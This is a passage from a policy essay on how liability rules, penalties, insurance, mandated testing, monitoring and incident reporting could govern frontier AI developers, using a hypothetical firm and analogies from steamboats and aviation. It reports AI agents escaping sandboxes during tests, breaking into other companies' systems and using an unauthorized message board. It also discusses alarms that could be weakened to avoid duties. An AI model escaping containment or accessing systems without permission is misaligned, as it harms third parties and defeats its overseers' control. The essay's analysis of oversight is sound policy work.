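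The *Sultana* was badly overloaded, and one of its boilers had been poorly repaired, contrary to the 1852 Act. By then, steamboats had sensible rules, but people were breaking them, so the obvious remedy was better enforcement. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871. Penalties had become more useful because there was now a known safe practice to enforce.

The American AI laws are closer to the 1838 Act in this respect. SB 53 doesn't specify how safe a model must be, much as the 1838 Act required "suitable" lifeboats without defining the word. In fairness to California's legislators, nobody has yet invented a pressure test for AI, which would push a model beyond its normal limits and let it fail harmlessly. The nearest equivalent is to turn off a model's safeguards inside a sandbox, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox in July.

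### How much of this applies to AI

Factory injuries are common enough that the studies could detect a 9% fall in them. An AI catastrophe would be much rarer. If the chance of one were 1% a year and penalties reduced it to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the penalties had worked.

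Regulators could count smaller incidents instead, such as sandbox escapes by AI agents. This is worth doing, but reducing small accidents doesn't guarantee fewer large ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from explosions. Hard hats and handrails reduce injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. An AI developer could likewise become very good at preventing sandbox escapes without learning whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

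The percentages also don't measure how any one kind of owner responds to inspections. A 9% fall in injuries combines the effects on owners who weigh the penalties, owners who are disorganized, and owners who hadn't noticed a hazard. The same inspections might do much more or much less in an industry with a different mix of owners.

Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?*, found that some inspections led managers to take safety measures that no standard required. But inspections had the biggest effect when inspectors cited employers for breaking the rule on protective equipment. An inspector can see at a glance whether a worker is wearing goggles. Tompa similarly suggests that workplace smoking bans succeeded partly because it is easy to tell whether people are obeying them.

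A few AI safety rules could be almost as clear, such as a ban on internet connections in test environments. A developer that expects an auditor every year will probably check for such connections before the auditor arrives. The factory studies are a reasonable guide to how companies would respond to such rules, although the weak results for large workplaces suggest the effect may be modest. The studies are a poor guide to how a developer would respond to a duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, because both the developer and the inspector may be unsure what that duty requires.

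## Whether penalties can reach a danger no one has yet identified

A fine can't make a developer remove a danger that nobody has thought of, but it might make the developer look for one. Legislators can encourage this search by making developers pay for whatever harm their models cause, which gives developers a reason to find out what that harm might be. They can also require the search and punish developers that skip it.

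### What it is worth to look

The economist Steven Shavell studied the first approach in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). He compared strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes however careful it was, with negligence, under which it pays only if it took too little care. According to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), his main result is that strict liability leads a company to learn as much about a risk as is worth learning, and then to take the right precautions.

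Suppose there is a 5% chance that Birch's next model has a hidden flaw that will cause $10 billion of harm. An investigation costing $20 million would show for certain whether the flaw exists, and a redesign costing $200 million would remove it. Under strict liability, launching without either has an expected cost of 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million. Redesigning the model without investigating costs $200 million. Investigating first costs $20 million plus a 5% chance of needing the $200 million redesign, for an expected total of $30 million. Birch therefore investigates, which is also what society would want.

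The answer changes if the state punishes only known breaches, if Birch can't pay for all the harm, or if Birch underestimates the danger.

| Situation | Do nothing | Redesign without investigating | Investigate first | Birch's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and Birch can pay in full | $500 million | $200 million | $30 million | Investigate |
| The state punishes only launches of models known to be flawed | $0 | $200 million | $30 million | Do nothing |
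| Strict liability, but Birch can pay at most $400 million | $20 million | $200 million | $30 million | Do nothing |
| Strict liability, but Birch thinks the chance of a flaw is 0.1% | $10 million | $200 million | $20.2 million | Do nothing |

In the second row, ignorance is free. An investigation could only bring Birch bad news that it would then have to act on.

The third row illustrates what economists call the judgment-proof problem, in which a company ignores the part of the harm it could never pay for. Investigating would be worthwhile for Birch only if it could pay more than $600 million. The largest developers can pay that, but the problem returns when a disaster is less likely and much worse. If the chance is one in 10,000 and the harm would be $1 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million, so a $20 million investigation is well worth its cost to society. A company that could pay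 at most $50 billion would expect to lose only $5 million by doing nothing.

In the last row, Birch has the money but doesn't think a flaw is likely enough to investigate. It would investigate if it thought the chance of a flaw was above about 0.2%. At 0.1%, it would investigate only if the damages exceeded $20.2 billion, more than twice the actual harm.

The example also assumes that an investigation always finds the flaw, which is least realistic for a danger nobody has imagined. Suppose the search has only a 10% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and Birch can't design a fix without knowing what is wrong. Investigating then has an expected cost of $471 million, compared with $500 million for doing nothing. Investigating would be worthwhile as long as the chance of finding the flaw was above about 4%. Strict liability can therefore give Birch a reason to search even when the search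 will probably fail, which is a great advantage over a rule that lists particular tests. But $450 million of the $471 million comes from harm that the search would fail to prevent.

Strict liability could also lead Birch not to launch. If the model would earn $300 million, Birch would do better to withhold it than to accept an expected cost of $471 million. This works even if nobody identifies the flaw, provided Birch takes the 5% seriously.

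### What a company should have found out

Strict liability is the exception in accident law. Courts usually apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, as Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, explains. The incentive to investigate under negligence depends on how a court treats a company that didn't know about the danger. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe four possible rules:

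- The court treats the failure to investigate as negligent in itself, so the company pays for any harm it causes.
- The court expects the precautions that an informed company would have taken, whether or not it made sense to investigate.
- The court expects those precautions only if it made sense to investigate.
- The court judges the company's precautions by what it actually knew.

In the original example, Birch would investigate under any of the first three rules, because a $20 million search is sensible when there is a 5% chance of a $10 billion disaster. It would also investigate under the fourth rule if it knew about the 5% chance. A court would then expect it to spend $200 million redesigning the model to avoid an expected harm of $500 million, and investigating is a cheaper way to meet that standard.

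The fourth rule fails when the company has only a slight suspicion of a flaw. If Birch thinks the chance of a flaw is 1%, the expected harm is $100 million, so a $200 million redesign doesn't look worthwhile, and Birch can launch without one and owe nothing. Society would still be better off if Birch investigated, at an expected cost of $22 million. In this example, Birch should investigate whenever it puts the chance of a flaw between 0.2% and 2%, but the fourth rule gives it no legal reason to. Those chances are all far below the "high probability" that willful blindness requires.

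Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that their negligence rules can also describe regulatory standards backed by fines. The choice among the rules therefore matters for the EU's AI Act, under which the Commission can fine negligent breaches. If the Commission considers only what a developer knew, a developer that runs fewer tests can be fined for less. Developers have a much stronger incentive to test if the Commission also considers what they should have found out.

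Under even the strictest of the four rules, a company that runs every investigation a reasonable developer would run has met its legal duty, and owes nothing if those investigations would miss the danger. The original Birch is in that position, and only strict liability would give it a reason to look further.

Shavell and the economist Louis Kaplow found that negligence rules can also make companies spend *too much* on information. A company that learns exactly how much care the law requires, and takes it, is not liable for any harm that still happens. The information is then worth more to the company than to everyone else, and some of the spending may go to lawyers rather than engineers.

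### When insurance rewards ignorance

Insurance could help with the judgment-proof problem, since an insurer can pay for harm that a developer can't. But it can also weaken a developer's incentive to learn how dangerous its model is. Suppose an insurer charges the same premium to every developer that hasn't investigated its model. A developer that investigates may discover that its model is dangerous and face much higher costs. A cautious company might prefer the average premium to this gamble, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle call "classification risk".

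Insurance also often pays on behalf of the person at fault. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of companies had to pay with their own money.

A better insurance policy can fix part of this. In one design that Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe, everyone pays the same premium, and if a company investigates and finds that its activity is dangerous, the insurer reimburses it for the extra precautions it takes. The company then investigates, because discovering a problem costs it nothing.

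The model assumes that insurers can check how careful a company is and that the company could pay for the worst accident itself. The second assumption is false for an AI catastrophe. The first is more plausible, because an insurer with billions of dollars at stake might examine a developer's safeguards more thoroughly than a state agency with a small budget. But an insurer has to estimate a risk before it can price it, and there are no past AI catastrophes to base an estimate on, so it will probably charge most for the dangers it already understands.

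### Charging for near-misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to rely much more on liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law imposes strict liability for such activities, which are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when people are careful. His framework, as Harvard College (2026) summarized it for a February talk, also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

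Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. A court could never collect damages after such a disaster (the judgment-proof problem), so he would have courts collect them earlier, in smaller cases where the developer's conduct also created a risk of catastrophe.

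Suppose a way of training models has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million, but no court will ever collect damages for it. A court could instead add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens. The developer would then expect to pay 10% of $1.01 billion, or $101 million, which equals the total expected harm from both events.

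This also helps when a manager thinks a catastrophe is impossible. The manager may still accept that small accidents happen, and would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. If the developer learned about the catastrophic danger at all, it would be through trying to prevent small accidents.

But a developer could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk. Suppose its agents keep escaping from tests and breaking into other companies. It can spend $5 million to block the escape route or $80 million to change the training that makes the agents try to escape. If either would stop the accidents, it will choose the cheaper one, and the agents will still be inclined to escape when it releases them. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that liability could lead companies to eliminate warning shots without reducing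 catastrophic risk much. He would therefore base punitive damages heavily on how closely preventing an accident correlates with reducing catastrophic risk, so that a developer pays most for the kind of accident whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

That principle is right, but to apply it a court would have to know how the small accident is related to the catastrophe, which it can't know if nobody understands the hazard. If one expert witness put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 and another put it at one in 1,000, their estimates would imply punitive damages of $100 million and $10 billion for the same accident.

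American law presents further obstacles. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which wouldn't include Birch's. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 100 times the compensation. Legislators could change the first rule but not the second, though they could impose the same charge as a civil penalty, which is subject to other constitutional limits.

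Some dangerous flaws also show no sign before they cause a catastrophe, so there is no earlier incident to penalize.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, mainly to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil's opponents mostly think liability is useful but shouldn't come first.

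*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving up some liability in exchange for supervision. Developers could join a private oversight body authorized by the government. If the body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This protection would weaken the incentive to discover kinds of misuse that the certifier hadn't thought of. It wouldn't necessarily cover a developer whose own agents attacked another company, since no customer would be involved.

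### Duties that come before understanding

The other approach is to penalize developers who fail to test for dangers. A developer who skips a required test has broken a rule whether or not the test would have found anything, so a penalty can apply even when no rule covers the hazard itself.

If Birch thinks the chance of a flaw is only 0.1%, then under strict liability it would investigate only if it expected to pay more than $20.2 billion for a disaster. If the law instead required the investigation, and the state had a 50% chance of penalizing a company that skipped it, a fine of just over $40 million would be enough. This smaller fine would work even if Birch doubted that the flaw existed, as long as it believed the chance of being penalized was that high.

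Legislators can impose several duties of this kind.

| Duty | A breach that an inspector could recognize | How the duty could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | The developer tested an older version | Nobody has thought of the right test |
| Monitor its behavior | The monitors were off while agents were running | The harm looks like ordinary activity |
| Report incidents | An incident in the developer's records never reached the regulator | Staff don't recognize it as an incident |
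| Stop on warning signs | A test continued after an alert that nobody could explain | The harm is done before the alert |
| Show that the model is safe before proceeding | The developer launched without approval | The evidence is convincing but wrong |

A duty to monitor could have helped even the original Birch. If the harm built up steadily over 13 weeks, monitoring that led Birch to withdraw the model after two would have prevented about 85% of it. Monitoring would have made no difference if the model had done all its damage in an afternoon.

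A duty to stop is unusual because it applies when people know least about the danger. It applies if AI agents are moving through a network and staff can't explain why. Stopping can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false. If each pause costs $1 million and one alert in 1,000 comes before a $10 billion disaster that the pause would prevent, each pause avoids $10 million in harm on average.

The EU's AI Act contains a duty like this for organizations that use high-risk AI systems. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that most of the duties on these organizations require only appropriate care, such as competent oversight and good data. The duty to suspend a system, however, is absolute once an organization has reason to think the system may present a risk. A similar rule for frontier developers would give legal force to the rule OpenAI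 adopted for itself after the attack.

Requiring a developer to show that its model is safe before launch goes furthest toward addressing unidentified dangers, because the developer must wait when nobody knows whether there is a problem. Most of the rules discussed so far would let it launch in that case. Governments already apply this kind of requirement to new medicines. Under such a rule, if the launch is worth $1 billion, Birch will pay $20 million for an investigation even if it is certain that the result will be good.

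Requiring proof of safety before release delays models that turn out to be harmless. A regulator may also be too cautious, since people will blame it for a disaster it allowed but rarely for a useful product it kept off the market. Proof of safety is also only as reliable as the theory behind it. Boeing, for example, could have shown any regulator a fuselage that survived 150,000 pressure cycles, but the test relied on an incomplete theory of how fuselages fail.

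### Obeying the form and missing the danger

A developer that has to investigate will be tempted to do it cheaply. If a $1 million study satisfies the inspector as well as a $20 million one, a fine for not investigating gives the developer no reason to pay for the better study. Strict liability would give it a reason, but only if it thinks there is a danger to find. A skeptical developer will therefore search poorly under either approach unless someone judges the quality of the search.

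Specific rules tell a developer exactly what to do and are easier to enforce, but they can encourage box-ticking. Broad principles cost more to enforce because someone has to judge each developer's methods. This is the main reason Schuett and colleagues pair their broad principles with close supervision. They recommend that regulators and independent third parties examine how developers carry out the principles, and that governments urgently build the expertise to do so.

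This plan depends on regulators being better at judging a developer's methods than at writing detailed rules. That seems plausible, since an inspector who couldn't have invented a good test for biological risks might still notice that a developer's testers had no training in biology. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can cope with uncertain rules, and they accept that more detailed rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong. They expect regulation to become more specific over time. For example, once several developers have learned that they must check before every test that internet access is blocked, there is little reason to leave the matter to judgment.

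American states have adopted only part of this plan. SB 53 gives developers the flexibility that Schuett and colleagues want, but it doesn't create a regulator to routinely examine whether the developers' frameworks are any good. The audits in Illinois won't settle that either, since they check only compliance.

A law could also require a result and leave the method to the company. For example, it might say that no agent may enter another organization's computers without permission. Such a duty seems to cover unknown hazards, because the reason for a failure doesn't matter. Reed and colleagues studied such duties in data protection and British financial regulation, and found that they weaken in practice. Regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies suggest that a company that followed it will only have to fix the problem. Regulators also expect companies to manage risks through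 internal controls. No system of controls prevents every failure, so it is hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one.

Reed and colleagues conclude that a duty to achieve a result becomes something like a duty of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute. If they are right, a law that appears to impose strict liability may work like a negligence rule, and Birch could again avoid liability by showing that it followed the accepted procedures.

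The evidence isn't about frontier developers, and some of it shows regulators refusing to be lenient. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defense, saying that an organization is responsible for the systems it chooses to use. A catastrophe would also be much harder to dismiss as an isolated failure than a data protection breach. Leniency might matter more for near-misses, which regulators most need to learn from.

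Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft helped to fund, also point out that a company that monitors its AI closely creates evidence against itself and takes on a duty to intervene, while one that barely monitors it can plausibly say that it didn't know. A duty to stop after every unexplained alert could strengthen the incentive to monitor less, because the easiest way for a developer to comply might be to make the alarm less sensitive. Legislators would have to regulate the alarm as well as the response, for example by letting an auditor stage a harmless escape and see whether the alarm goes off.

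### The cost to candor

Regulators depend on developers to tell them about new dangers, so they have reason to punish failures to report, but also to be careful about punishing developers who come forward.

Bonta's lawsuit could make developers less open, because it relies partly on what OpenAI itself disclosed about the Hugging Face attack and its other losses of control. Other developers' lawyers can see that OpenAI was sued after publishing a detailed technical report, and that Google, which disclosed much less, faced less trouble that autumn. It is too soon to know whether the suit has had this effect. Bonta could reply that OpenAI had little choice about disclosing an attack that its victim had already announced, and that he needed subpoenas to get some of the rest.

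A developer that has had an incident nobody else knows about might compare the costs in this way. Let *C* be the cost of the lawsuits that follow if the incident becomes known, *S* the extra penalty for having hidden it, and *t* the chance that the state finds out anyway. The developer will report the incident if

*C* < *t* × (*C* + *S*)

If *C* is $100 million and *t* is 20%, the extra penalty must exceed $400 million. California's maximum of $1 million for failing to report an incident hardly affects the decision. The state could raise *t* by protecting employees who speak up, as SB 53 does. It could also reduce the cost of reporting. If prompt reporting cost a developer only $5 million, while hiding the incident still risked the full $100 million, reporting would be cheaper even without an extra penalty.

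American aviation has used this method since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The FAA responded by inviting pilots and others to report their mistakes. People were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA finds a violation, it will generally not fine or suspend a person who reported it to NASA within ten days. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, nor does it protect anyone the FAA has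 found in violation during the previous five years. Even when the immunity applies, the FAA can record the violation using evidence it obtained elsewhere.

These conditions would separate Alder from Elm fairly well. Alder skipped its test on purpose, so reporting that would give it no protection. Elm lost track of its test by mistake and could report that safely, at least the first time. In OpenAI's case, a similar scheme might have covered the sightings in May and the alert in June, when nobody outside had been hurt. It probably wouldn't have covered the attack itself, which resembles an accident. That seems about right, because the early reports would have done the most good.

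Sharing reports matters most for hazards that nobody yet understands. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of noticing an early sign of some danger in a given month. If they all share what they see, there is a 41% chance that everyone hears about it that month. If fear of lawsuits keeps each developer quiet half the time, the chance falls to about 23%.

Anonymity is harder to copy because the AI industry has only a handful of large developers. A pilot's report is one among thousands, but people in the industry could easily tell who had filed an anonymous report of 1,200 agents using an unauthorized message board. An AI scheme would therefore have to rely on legal protection rather than secrecy. Private lawsuits are another gap, because even if the state promises not to fine a developer, a company whose servers the agents damaged will still want compensation, and it should probably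 get it.

Reporting an incident is also different from explaining it. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which lets its investigators look for causes without deciding who pays. The three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents were in a much weaker position, because OpenAI's invitation didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, where the problem may have started. An investigator with a legal right to the records of those incidents could have asked how the training produced the behavior. Developers would be more willing to answer frankly if prosecutors couldn't use their answers, but prosecutors should still be free to collect the same facts themselves.

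Immunity also has drawbacks. Elm may fix its problems more slowly if it knows that reporting them will protect it, and the public may reasonably resent a company that avoids punishment by confessing. These drawbacks are easier to accept for a near-miss than for a disaster.

### Information requests and court orders

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models to evaluate them, and require developers to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. Refusing is itself a breach, so the Commission can punish a developer for withholding information before anyone knows whether that information would have revealed a danger.

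It is less clear whether these powers cover a model that is still being tested. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so a developer can argue that an accident during an internal test falls outside the Act. The opposing argument is that the Act calls for developers to evaluate the most powerful models before selling them, and that the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. On that view, a model that eventually goes on sale was subject to safety duties all along.

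Neither argument clearly covers a model that the developer never intends to sell. In the Hugging Face attack, the Commission would have a stronger claim to information about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, than about the research model that did most of the damage. The Act makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that exception was written for planned trials, and OpenAI never planned for its agents to reach the real world.

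Ball suggests avoiding this problem by regulating the company rather than the model. The rules would then apply to every model a frontier developer builds, including those it uses only internally, and to its research practices. This would suit unknown hazards better, since a developer is likely to encounter a new danger first in its own laboratory.

Courts can reach internal testing too. If Bonta gets the court order he wants on testing, OpenAI would have to comply even if no statute requires the same precautions. A judge could punish a breach as contempt of court without deciding again whether the testing was dangerous. The judge could also appoint an outside monitor to check on the company and report back.

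Such an order binds only one company and usually comes after something has gone wrong, so it is likely to be aimed at the last accident. An order to block one route to the internet would do little once agents had found another. But an order requiring OpenAI to report every escape, and allowing the monitor to demand new tests in response, could keep up with dangers the judge had never heard of.
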